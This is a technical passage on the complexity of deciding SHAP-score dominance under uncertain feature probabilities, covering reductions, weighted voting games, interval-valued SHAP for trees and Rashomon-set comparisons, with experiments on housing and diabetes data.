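Two dominance queries decide ambiguity on any instance, because x is ambiguous exactly when neither g nor x dominates the other. A fast algorithm for dominance would therefore give a fast algorithm for ambiguity on every tree. But the standard definition of coNP-hardness requires a translation into a single query with the same answer, so proving coNP-hardness still requires the argument from vertex cover.

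### Thresholds other than 0

REGION-MAX-SHAP was easier to prove hard than REGION-AMBIGUITY because its instances can include any threshold q. A direct reduction from it to dominance could compare x with a dummy feature, but only when q = 0, because a dummy always scores 0. For any other q, this comparison would need a feature that scores q everywhere. Such a feature must affect the output, so adding it changes the classifier and may also change the score of x.

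The simple construction for REGION-MAX-SHAP can include such a feature because its classifier rejects every entity in which x0 is 0. The previous section added a feature t with a known probability α and changed the classifier so that, when x0 is 0, it accepts exactly if t is 1. This raises the score of x0 by α/2. The score of t is −α/2 at every point of the region. Revealing t before x0 changes nothing, because x0 is still 1 and the classifier ignores t. Revealing t after x0 lowers the expected output from α to 0, and each order has probability 1/2.

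The score of x0 minus the score of t is therefore the original score of x0 plus α, so t dominates x0 exactly when the original score never exceeds −α. In the example with three nodes and k = 1, the highest original score is −1/30 on the path and −1/15 on the triangle. If α = 1/20, the score of x0 can exceed that of t by 1/60 on the path but is always at least 1/60 lower on the triangle. For larger graphs, we can choose α slightly above 2/(n(n + 1)(n + 2)), where n is now the number of nodes.

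In this version, the tree with t uses both features being compared, so removing unused features doesn't make dominance easy. This matters in practice because an analyst can see that a tree never tests g, and would have no reason to compare g with x0.

### Null players

In game theory, a null player is one who adds nothing to any coalition. The dummy argument needs two properties of the Shapley value. A null player must score 0, and removing a null player must not change anyone else's score. In *Null Players Out? Linear Values for Games with Variable Supports* (1999), Derks and Haller call the second property "null player out" and derive necessary and sufficient conditions for it among linear values that satisfy a weak symmetry condition and give null players 0.

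For scores whose weights depend only on coalition size, the condition follows from the proof above. The weight for size i among n features must equal the sum of the weights for sizes i and i + 1 among n + 1 features. If this fails for some size i, then adding a null player changes the score of x in the game where x adds 1 to every coalition of size i and 0 to all others.

Many other scores, including the Banzhaf value, meet this condition. The Banzhaf value gives each of the 2^(n−1) coalitions without x the same weight, 1/2^(n−1), as if a fair coin toss decided whether each other feature is revealed before x. Adding a dummy feature replaces each coalition with two, one with the dummy and one without, and their weights add up to the original: 1/2^n + 1/2^n = 1/2^(n−1). The raw Banzhaf count, which gives every coalition weight 1, fails the condition because adding a dummy feature doubles every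 other feature's count.

*Weighted nucleoli*, an article on a different family of solutions, notes that one property can imply the other when a solution is efficient, meaning that the players' payoffs add up to the worth of the full coalition. Removing a null player does not change that total, so if everyone else's payoff stays the same, the null player's payoff must have been 0. This argument does not apply to the Banzhaf value, which is not efficient, but a null player still scores 0 because all its gains are 0.

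With these two properties, the dummy argument also works for Banzhaf scores, but it only transfers hardness already proved. A proof for one kind of weight may fail for another. *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression* (2026) gives an example from a related field, where the players are training points and the worth of a set is whether a nearest-neighbour classifier gets a query right. An earlier hardness proof for Banzhaf values was based on counting the coalitions in which a voter changes the outcome of a weighted vote. Because Shapley weights depend on coalition size, the paper instead starts from the problem of counting subsets with a given sum, and first modifies it so that all solutions have the same size.

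The simple vertex-cover tree also works with Banzhaf weights if we set ε = 1/2^k. Suppose C is a cover with ℓ nodes. The size rule applies if the coin tosses reveal all n − ℓ nodes outside C but not w, and w is 1. This has probability 2^(ℓ−k)/2^(n+1), which is at most 1/2^(n+1) exactly when ℓ is at most k. If C instead misses an edge, the edge rule alone applies with probability at least (3/4)/2^n, which is larger than 1/2^(n+1). The Banzhaf score of x0 therefore reaches −1/2^(n+1) exactly when the graph has a cover with at most k nodes. For the path and the triangle with k = 1, the highest scores are −1/16 and −1/8. Adding t with α = 5/2^(n+3) makes dominance coNP-hard for Banzhaf scores as well. However, the differences between the scores shrink exponentially with n. Under Shapley's weights, they shrink only like a power of n.

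### Exchanging the outputs

A still simpler translation swaps the classifier's outputs 0 and 1. This reverses the sign of every score, because a coalition's worth φ(S) becomes 1 − φ(S) and the 1s cancel when we subtract one worth from another. So some point in the region has a score of at least q for the original classifier exactly when some point in the region has a score of at most −q for the new one. Cifuentes and colleagues use this equivalence to transfer hardness from REGION-MAX-SHAP to REGION-MIN-SHAP.

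Unlike the step from ambiguity to dominance, this translation is correct for every instance, and applying it twice restores the original classifier. Exchanging the outputs doesn't change whether a feature is ambiguous or whether its score is 0 somewhere, but it reverses every dominance relation. In the vertex-cover trees, x0 never dominates g if the graph has at least one edge, because x0 has a negative score at the corner for the empty set. After the exchange, g never dominates x0, and the hard question is whether x0 dominates g.

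The exchange is useful only if the new classifier has a short description. For a tree we swap the labels of the leaves, and for a circuit we add a NOT gate. For a DNF formula, the exchange can increase the size exponentially. For example, if the formula is an OR of m terms, each an AND of two features that appear in no other term, its negation needs 2^m terms in DNF. We can add a dummy feature to any kind of classifier, because the description does not change.

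### Relevancy and minimal covers

Vertex covers also appear in proofs about logical explanations, which don't involve probabilities. Capdevielle and Cifuentes translate a graph into a tree whose features are the graph's nodes. For each edge, the tree rejects the entity in which both ends are 0 and all other nodes are 1. It accepts every other entity, including the one in which every node is 1.

A set of features is a sufficient reason for accepting the all-one entity if fixing those features at 1 rules out every rejected entity. The set must contain at least one end of every edge, so the sufficient reasons are the vertex covers, and the minimal sufficient reasons are the covers from which we cannot drop any node. For the path with edges ab and bc, the tree rejects only 001 and 100 (values in the order a, b, c), and the minimal sufficient reasons are {b} and {a, c}.

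For decision trees, we can decide in polynomial time whether a feature is relevant, meaning that it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient reason. Every node in a minimal cover has an edge whose other end is not in the cover, since otherwise we could drop the node. To test whether a node belongs to a minimal cover, we therefore check each of its edges to see whether a cover can leave out the other end. The same idea works for the larger sets of features that arise from arbitrary trees.

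Capdevielle and Cifuentes then consider two harder versions of the question. One is whether some minimal sufficient reason contains every feature in a given set Y. Their algorithm tries one edge for each feature in Y, so it runs in polynomial time when the size of Y is fixed, but its running time grows exponentially with that size. They prove that the problem is NP-complete in general by reduction from 3-colouring, which is deciding whether each node of a graph can be given one of three colours so that no edge joins two nodes of the same colour.

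Their reduction turns each node to be coloured into three colour nodes and a control node joined to all three. An edge joins two colour nodes if choosing both would give one node two colours or give two neighbours the same colour. The question is whether some minimal cover contains all the control nodes. If one does, the colour nodes outside it are a consistent choice of colours, because no edge joins two nodes outside a cover. Every node also receives a colour, because we could drop a control node from the cover if all its neighbours were in the cover, and the cover would not be minimal.

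The other version, counting the minimal sufficient reasons that contain x, is #P-complete. The proof adds two nodes to the graph, connected only to each other, much as the proof for dominance adds g to the features, although these nodes are relevant features rather than dummies. Every minimal cover contains exactly one of the two, so the number of minimal covers containing a particular one equals the number of minimal covers of the original graph. Counting those was already known to be #P-complete.

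### Recognising a dummy

Adding a dummy takes no computation, but recognising one in an existing classifier can be hard. Capdevielle and Cifuentes call a feature useful if changing its value changes the output on at least one entity, so a dummy is a feature that is not useful. They show that recognising a dummy is closely related to deciding whether two classifiers are equivalent, meaning they give the same output on every entity.

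If we have a test for equivalence, we can set x to 0 and to 1 and compare the two resulting classifiers. They are equivalent exactly when x is a dummy. In the other direction, if we have a test for dummies and want to compare classifiers M1 and M2, we can introduce a new switch feature s and build the classifier

(M1 and s) or (M2 and not s).

The switch is a dummy exactly when M1 and M2 are equivalent. The classifier containing the switch has the same form as the earlier selector classifier, with the classifiers M1 and M2 in place of the features t and u.

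Testing equivalence and recognising dummies both take polynomial time for decision trees and are coNP-complete for DNF formulas. (Usefulness is in NP and being a dummy is in coNP, so the paper's placement of usefulness in coNP is a slip.) Capdevielle and Cifuentes describe the complexity as unknown for deterministic and decomposable circuits in which NOT gates apply only to single features.

There is at least a fast randomised test for these circuits, because their expected outputs are easy to compute. We draw each of the other features' probabilities at random from 2n evenly spaced values between 0 and 1, then compare the expected outputs with x set to 0 and to 1. If x is a dummy, the two are always equal. Otherwise, their difference is a nonzero polynomial of degree less than n, so it is 0 for fewer than half of the possible draws. Repeating the test makes the chance of missing a useful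 feature as small as we like.

A global sufficient reason is a set of features whose values determine a classifier's output on every entity. The smallest one consists of all the features that are not dummies. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, note that such sets often include nearly every feature because the standard is so strict. They also consider a weaker requirement, that fixing the chosen features preserves the output with at least a given probability, averaged over entities. For decision trees, they can find in polynomial time a set that meets this requirement and from which no feature can be dropped. The corresponding problem for a single entity is NP-hard.

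### Weighted voting games

Researchers studied the complexity of voting power before that of SHAP scores, and dummy players have a similar role in that work. In a weighted voting game, each player has a weight, and a coalition succeeds if its total weight reaches a quota. Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra (2008), in *The Complexity of Power-Index Comparison*, give the example of weights 8, 7 and 2 with a quota of 9. Any two players reach the quota together and no player reaches it alone, so all three have equal power despite different weights. Our three-feature classifier, which rejects whenever at least two features are 1, is the same game with the outputs swapped.

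The Shapley–Shubik index measures a player's power as the probability that the player brings the total weight up to the quota when players join in random order. It is a special case of the SHAP score. Take a classifier that accepts when the total weight of the features with value 1 reaches the quota, let every feature of the entity have value 1, and set each feature's probability of being 1 to 0. A coalition's worth is then 1 if its weight reaches the quota and 0 otherwise, so each feature's SHAP score equals the corresponding player's index.

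A player can have a positive weight and still be a dummy. With weights 4, 4 and 1 and a quota of 8, the third player never makes a difference, because no coalition of the other two has weights that add up to 7. In general, a player of weight 1 makes a difference only if the weights of some of the others add up to the quota minus 1. Deciding whether a list of numbers has a subset with a given sum is NP-complete, so recognising a dummy player is coNP-complete.

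The classifiers in this example are perceptrons, which are neural networks with no hidden layer. Barceló and colleagues prove that finding a smallest sufficient reason for one entity takes polynomial time for perceptrons, whereas the decision version of this problem is NP-complete for trees. Recognising dummy features, however, is easy for trees and hard for perceptrons.

*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* shows that computing baseline SHAP scores, which fill in missing features from a fixed entity, is hard for neural networks with sigmoid units, by a reduction from the problem of recognising dummy players. A score of 0 identifies a dummy in a voting game because adding a player never turns success into failure. No gain is therefore negative, and a player scores 0 only if all its gains are 0. This inference fails for general classifiers. For example, the selector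 s is not a dummy, but it scores 0 under the uniform distribution because its positive and negative gains cancel.

Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra prove that deciding in which of two voting games a given player has the higher index is complete for PP. PP is the class of problems in which the answer is "yes" exactly when more than half of all strings of a certain length pass a polynomial-time check. It contains NP and is probably much larger. The problem is in PP because one check can cover both games, with half of the strings assigned to each. A string assigned to the first game passes if it describes a case where the player is decisive, and a string assigned to the second passes unless it describes such a case. More than half of all strings then pass exactly when the player is decisive more often in the first game than in the second.

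Their definition requires both games to have the same number of players, so they add players of weight 0 to the smaller game. This leaves every index with the null-player-out property unchanged. The raw Banzhaf count lacks this property, so for it they add players whose weight equals the quota. Any coalition with such a player already meets the quota without the original players, so it adds nothing to their counts.

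Proving hardness again takes more work for Shapley's weights than for Banzhaf's. The raw Banzhaf count can exactly represent the number of solutions to any counting problem in #P, but the raw Shapley–Shubik index, which is the number of orders in which a player is decisive, cannot. The index is a sum of terms i!(n − i − 1)!, where n is the number of players, and these terms are all even when n is at least 4. When n is 3 or less, the index is at most 6, so it can never be 7, for example. Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra therefore use a looser kind of reduction, which allows some computation on the index afterwards.

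Comparing two players within one game is easier, because a player with a larger weight never has a lower index, and only ties are hard to detect. With a region of distributions, we have to compare different games again. For a voting classifier and the all-one entity, each corner of the region corresponds to a different game. At a corner where a feature has probability 1, the feature has the value 1 whether or not we reveal it, so it is a dummy and its weight always counts towards the quota. By the null-player-out property, the other features have the same scores as in a game without this player and with the quota lowered by its weight. REGION-MAX-SHAP is then the problem of deciding whether we can remove some players in this way so that x's index reaches q.

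Similar questions appear in work on manipulating votes. *Control by Adding Players to Change or Maintain the Shapley-Shubik* (2024) proves that deciding whether adding players can change or maintain a player's power in the desired way is complete for NP^PP, the class of problems that would be in NP if the algorithm checking a short proof could call a solver for PP. *Control by Deleting Players from Weighted Voting Games Is NP^PP-Complete* (2025) proves the corresponding result for deleting players under the Penrose–Banzhaf index, another name for the Banzhaf value.

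REGION-MAX-SHAP has the same structure, a search over corners with a score to compute at each. For trees, computing the score takes polynomial time, so the query is in NP. For any classifier whose output is easy to compute, including voting classifiers, a solver for PP is enough to compute the score, so the query is in NP^PP and dominance is in coNP^PP. The results on adding and deleting players suggest that the queries may be as hard for voting classifiers as these bounds allow, but don't prove it, because removing a player at a corner also lowers the quota.

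## Dominance tests on data, and cases that can be decided quickly

Cifuentes and colleagues used Californian housing data to study how often a trained tree leaves a feature ranking unsettled, and how uncertain the distribution has to be before it does, which the hardness proofs don't show. The data has few enough features to check every corner of the region. For larger models, how long a dominance test takes depends on which quantities are uncertain. The test is fast for linear models, and for decision trees when the distribution is known and only the leaf values are uncertain.

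### The California Housing experiment

The California Housing dataset has 20,640 rows, one for each small district in the state. The task is to predict whether a district's median house value is above average. Cifuentes and colleagues used eight features and made them all binary. They split the seven numerical ones, such as median income and population, at their averages. For ocean proximity, they assigned 0 to inland districts and 1 to the other four categories.

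They removed rows with missing values, trained a decision tree on 70% of the data and tested it on the rest. The tree could not split a node with fewer than 100 training samples. Its accuracy was 80.0%, and 76.5% of the districts it predicted to be above average really were. The results were similar when they limited the tree to five levels instead.

To simulate an analyst with limited data, they drew five samples of equal size from the dataset and computed the share of rows in each sample where a feature is 1. The feature's interval is centred on the median of the five shares and extends one standard deviation of the shares either side. They repeated this for sample sizes from 0.1% to 50% of the data. At 0.4%, a sample has about 80 rows, and an interval around 1/2 typically extends about 0.055 each way. At 6.4%, a sample has 16 times as many rows, and the intervals are about a quarter as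 wide.

Finally, they picked 20 entities at random and computed the score of every feature at all 256 corners of each region, which makes 40,960 scores per region. Because there were only eight features, they wrote out each SHAP polynomial in full and substituted the probabilities instead of using the polynomial-time algorithm for trees. By the corner argument, a ranking that is the same at every corner holds throughout the region.

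### Settled and unsettled rankings

For one entity that Cifuentes and colleagues describe, samples of 0.4% give ocean proximity and median income higher scores than the other six features everywhere in the region, but the intervals for these two features overlap. Median income scores higher than ocean proximity at 4 of the 256 corners, so neither feature dominates the other. With samples of 6.4%, the two intervals no longer overlap, and ocean proximity is certain to rank first.

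At a corner, all eight estimates are off by the full half-width of their intervals, and some of these combinations of errors may be much less likely than others. The four exceptions therefore do not mean that the usual order has a 1.6% chance of being wrong. An analyst can still use the list of exceptions to see which errors would reverse the order, and then measure those probabilities more carefully.

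The earlier example, in which median housing age dominates longitude, latitude and population despite overlapping intervals, uses the same entity with samples of 0.4%. With samples of 6.4%, the intervals for longitude and latitude still overlap considerably, and latitude ranks below longitude at only 179 corners.

With samples of 6.4% of the dataset, the top three features were still unsettled for 4 of the 20 entities. With samples of 12.8%, the full ranking was unsettled for 10. At that size the five samples together cover about half of the dataset, so a ranking can remain unsettled even with a lot of data. Many of the unsettled full rankings may involve only features near the bottom with almost equal scores, which matters less to most users than a change in the top three.

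These counts come from one tree and one dataset. With only 20 entities, a count of 4 is compatible with a true share from about 6% to 44%. The assumption of independent features is also doubtful. California runs from north-west to south-east, so northern districts tend to lie further west, and a product distribution does not capture this correlation between latitude and longitude.

The intervals may also be too short. If the five shares are roughly normally distributed, each interval contains the share in the full dataset less than 90% of the time. If misses are also independent, all eight intervals contain their full-dataset shares less than half the time. A cautious analyst would therefore want wider intervals, which would leave at least as many rankings unsettled.

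The experiment is also a weak test of running time, because 256 corners are easy to check. A mortality dataset discussed later in this section has 79 features. If they were all binary and all their probabilities were uncertain, the region would have about 6 × 10^23 corners.

### Linear models

Checking corners is slow because a SHAP polynomial can multiply many probabilities together, so the worse end of one feature's interval may depend on the ends chosen for the others. In a linear model, the worse end cannot depend on those other choices.

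Suppose that a model outputs a number, b plus the sum of w_x · x over all features x, where b and the weights w_x are known. Aas, Jullum and Løland prove in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) that if the features are independent, revealing x changes the expected output by the same amount whichever features are already known. Shapley's weights add up to 1, so this amount is the score of x. For binary features, it is

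SHAP(M, e, x) = w_x(e(x) − p_x).

We derive a test for dominance directly from the formula. The score of x depends only on p_x, and the score of y only on p_y. The region allows every combination of values from the two intervals, so it has a corner where x has its lowest score and y its highest. Therefore x dominates y exactly when the lowest score of x is at least the highest score of y. Each extreme occurs at an end of that feature's interval, so the test takes four simple calculations, however many other features there are.

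For example, let w_x = 3 and w_y = 2, and let both features equal 1 in the entity. If p_x lies between 0.2 and 0.4, the score of x lies between 1.8 and 2.4. If p_y lies between 0.1 and 0.3, the score of y lies between 1.4 and 1.8. So x dominates y, and the two tie when p_x = 0.4 and p_y = 0.1. If p_y could be as low as 0, y could score 2, and x would no longer dominate it.

For linear models, unlike decision trees, comparing separate SHAP intervals always gives the right answer, because no probability affects both scores.

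The formula applies to the numerical output. If a threshold turns the weighted sum into a yes or no, the classifier is a perceptron, and even a single score is intractable to compute. For logistic regression, the test works for the log-odds, which are a linear function of the features, but not for the predicted probability, whose scores are #P-hard to compute.

### Uncertain leaf values

Dominance is also easy to decide for decision trees when only the leaf values are uncertain. In *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fix the distribution and the structure of the tree, and let the leaf values vary. Their trees output a probability, such as the probability that a patient has diabetes. A leaf's value is the share of its training samples in the target class, so it is unreliable when the leaf has few samples.

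Under a fixed distribution, the score of x is linear in the leaf values:

score of x = Σ a_(x,ℓ) · v_ℓ, summed over all leaves ℓ,

where v_ℓ is the value of leaf ℓ. The coefficient a_(x,ℓ) is the average change in the probability of reaching ℓ when x is revealed. This is also the SHAP score of x in a copy of the tree that accepts at ℓ and rejects at every other leaf, so for binary features and a product distribution each coefficient takes polynomial time to compute.

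Consider a tree that first tests x. If x is 0, it stops at leaf A. If x is 1, it tests y and stops at leaf B when y is 0 and leaf C when y is 1. In the entity, x and y are both 1, and p_x = p_y = 1/2. The table gives the probability of reaching each leaf.

| Features revealed | Leaf A | Leaf B | Leaf C |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| x | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| y | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| x and y | 0 | 0 | 1 |

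Averaging the changes over the two orders, and writing A, B and C for the leaf values, we get

score of x = −A/2 + B/8 + 3C/8 and score of y = −3B/8 + 3C/8.

To decide how far the leaf values can vary, Zhu and colleagues add s virtual samples of unknown class to the training data, without assuming which leaves they fall into. If a leaf has N real samples, n of them in the target class, and receives m virtual ones, its value can be anywhere from n/(N + m) to (n + m)/(N + m). The statistician Peter Walley, whose imprecise Dirichlet model gives the same bounds, recommended small values of s such as 1 or 2.

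Finding the lowest score of x requires choosing both the classes of the virtual samples and their leaves. The classes are easy. Where the coefficient is positive, the score is lowest if none of the virtual samples belong to the target class, and where it is negative, the score is lowest if they all do. The score then falls by

Σ α_ℓ · m_ℓ/(N_ℓ + m_ℓ),

where α_ℓ is a_(x,ℓ) · v_ℓ for a positive coefficient and |a_(x,ℓ)| · (1 − v_ℓ) for a negative one.

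Each further sample in the same leaf lowers the score by less than the one before, so a greedy algorithm finds the distribution of samples that gives the lowest score. It places the samples one at a time, always in the leaf where the next sample lowers the score most. The algorithm checks every leaf before each placement, so placing s samples takes O(s|L|) steps, where |L| is the number of leaves. The highest score can be found in the same way.

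Zhu and colleagues give an example of distributing six virtual samples over four leaves. The leaves have 60, 50, 30 and 50 real samples, with α values of 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.50. The first virtual sample goes to the first leaf, where it lowers the score by 0.00984, slightly more than it would in the others. The next goes to the fourth leaf and the one after that to the third. After all six are placed, the leaves have 3, 0, 1 and 2 virtual samples, and the score has fallen by about 0.0575. There are 84 ways to distribute the six samples, and the number grows quickly for larger trees.

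### The margin between two features

Zhu and colleagues point out that comparing the resulting intervals can mislead, because two features may reach their extreme scores at different leaf values. For example, suppose that in the tree with leaves A, B and C, leaves A and B have 1,000 training samples each and values of 0.2 and 0.3. Leaf C has eight samples, six of them in the target class, so its value is 0.75.

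With s = 2, both scores change most if the two virtual samples fall into C, whose value can then be from 0.6 to 0.8. The score of x ranges from 0.1625 to 0.2375 and that of y from 0.1125 to 0.1875. These intervals overlap, so they do not determine which score is larger.

However, subtracting the two formulas gives

score of x − score of y = (B − A)/2.

The value of C cancels out because it affects both scores equally. The difference is 0.05 before we add any virtual samples, and two virtual samples can lower it by at most 0.0008, so x scores higher than y for all leaf values that the two samples allow.

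Zhu and colleagues call this difference the pairwise margin. It is linear in the leaf values, with coefficients a_(x,ℓ) − a_(y,ℓ), so the same greedy algorithm finds its lowest value in O(s|L|) steps. If that value is at least 0, x dominates y, where dominance is over leaf values instead of distributions. To confirm a ranking of n features, an analyst only needs to check the n − 1 margins between neighbours. If a check fails, the analyst may still be able to confirm a coarser ranking, for example that two features both rank above a third, even though the order of those two is unresolved.

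For the same kind of tree, deciding dominance takes polynomial time when the leaf values are uncertain but is coNP-complete when the feature probabilities are uncertain. Each leaf contributes separately to the score, and the leaves are connected only by the total number of virtual samples, whereas the probabilities are multiplied along the paths of the tree. Deciding dominance with both kinds of uncertainty would be at least as hard as the original problem, which is the special case s = 0.

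### Two patients in the Diabetes data

In their experiments, Zhu and colleagues rank one feature above another only if the two features' intervals are separated. They also use the word "dominance" for this stricter condition. They do not compute margins, and they leave ranking by margins to later work.

Their case study uses the Diabetes dataset, with eight clinical variables for 768 patients. The tree has depth 6 and a test accuracy of 0.76. The table gives the three highest-ranked features for two patients, with intervals for the absolute value of each score, at s = 2. The pessimistic interval covers every possible distribution of the virtual samples over the leaves. Each end of the averaging interval is an average, calculated on the assumption that the samples fall into leaves at random.

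| Patient | Feature | Score | Pessimistic interval | Averaging interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, predicted non-diabetic | glucose | −0.137 | [0.133, 0.141] | [0.135, 0.138] |
| | BMI | −0.130 | [0.122, 0.135] | [0.128, 0.131] |
| | age | −0.059 | [0.053, 0.073] | [0.057, 0.060] |
| 2, predicted diabetic | glucose | +0.357 | [0.334, 0.365] | [0.353, 0.359] |
| | diabetes pedigree | +0.108 | [0.099, 0.114] | [0.107, 0.109] |
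| | BMI | −0.093 | [0.084, 0.095] | [0.092, 0.094] |

For the first patient, the pessimistic intervals of glucose and BMI overlap between 0.133 and 0.135. Zhu and colleagues correctly conclude that both features are certain to rank above age. They also conclude that either could be the most important, but this does not follow from the overlap. As they note, the intervals may overlap even if glucose has the larger effect for all possible leaf values. Both scores are always negative, so the lowest value of the BMI score minus the glucose score would show whether glucose's effect is always at least as large as BMI's.

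The averaging intervals of glucose and BMI do not overlap, but this does not prove that glucose always has the larger effect. The ends of these intervals are averages, so some distributions of the virtual samples can produce a score outside them.

For the second patient, glucose clearly ranks first. The pessimistic intervals of pedigree and BMI are only 0.004 apart, so their order by absolute value is fragile, but the order by signed score is much more reliable because pedigree pushes the prediction towards diabetes and BMI away from it.

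### Forests and retrained models

The method extends to random forests, which average the outputs of many trees. A score is then linear in the leaf values of all the trees together. An exact calculation would have to track which leaves an input can reach at the same time. Zhu and colleagues instead choose the worst leaf in each tree separately for each virtual sample, even if no input could reach all of these leaves. The resulting intervals may be too wide but never too narrow. If we applied the same approximation to margins, a "yes" to dominance would still be reliable, but a "no" might be wrong.

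They also tested whether virtual samples realistically represent uncertainty about a model. They retrained each model on 100 random resamples of the training data, measured how much the scores varied, and compared this variation with the widths of their intervals. They did this on four datasets, including the 79-feature mortality data. The rank correlations were between 0.36 and 0.57 for single trees and between 0.80 and 0.92 for forests.

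Features with wide intervals tend to have scores that vary more after retraining, at least in forests. But a correlation between widths does not show that the intervals contain the new scores. Retraining can also change which features a tree tests and in what order, both of which the method assumes are fixed. This probably contributes to the weaker correlations for single trees.

### Comparisons across well-performing models

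Another approach is to let the model vary. Many models may fit the same data almost equally well but give different explanations. The set of all models in a class whose error stays below a chosen limit is called the Rashomon set. In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2023) rank one feature above another only if every model in this set agrees. They compare the absolute values of the features' contributions, after checking that the models agree on the signs.

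Like dominance, this gives a partial order. Laberge and colleagues prove that every relation in this order also holds in the rankings that existing approaches produce. Raising the error limit admits more models, so it can remove relations but not add them.

The Rashomon set is usually infinite or far too large to list, but Laberge and colleagues handle it efficiently for additive models (including linear regression), kernel ridge regression and random forests.

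For linear regression with squared error, the error of a weight vector w exceeds the smallest possible error by (w − ŵ)ᵀH(w − ŵ), where ŵ is the best weight vector and H is a matrix computed from the data. The weight vectors that exceed it by at most ε form an ellipsoid around ŵ. If the distribution is fixed, the score w_x(e(x) − p_x) is linear in the weights, and so is the difference between two scores. We can write this difference as a·w for some vector a. Its lowest value over the ellipsoid is

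a·ŵ − √(ε · aᵀH⁻¹a),

so one formula settles the comparison without any search.

Separate intervals can mislead again here, although they were reliable when the weights were known and the probabilities were not. If two features are strongly correlated in the data, a model can shift weight from one to the other with almost no loss of accuracy. The data then restrict the two weights jointly, so the lowest score of one feature and the highest score of the other may not occur in the same well-performing model.

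For random forests, Laberge and colleagues start from a pool of M trained trees and consider all forests that contain at least m of them. A forest's score for a feature is the average of its trees' scores, so the smallest difference between x and y in any of these forests is the average of the m smallest differences among the individual trees. Computing and sorting the trees' differences to find this average takes O(M log M) steps, although the number of forests grows exponentially with M.

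Suppose five trees give differences of 0.05, 0.04, 0.03, 0.01 and −0.02. If a forest must have at least three trees, the smallest average is (−0.02 + 0.01 + 0.03)/3, or about 0.007. Every such forest therefore ranks x above y, even though one tree does not. If the minimum is two trees, the smallest average is −0.005, and the features are no longer comparable.

The result for kernel ridge regression, which fits flexible curves to the data, concerns Integrated Gradients attributions, not SHAP scores. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's rate of change along a straight line from a reference input to the input being explained.

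For other models, researchers can draw a sample from the Rashomon set. *Practical and Efficient Rashomon Set Sampling for Model Interpretability*, by Li, Barnard and Deng, proposes a method that works with any reference model and error measure, and aims to return a small number of well-performing models with diverse attributions. A single sampled model in which y scores higher than x refutes the claim that x always ranks at least as high. If x scores at least as high as y in every sampled model, the claim is still unproven, because y may score higher in a model outside the sample.
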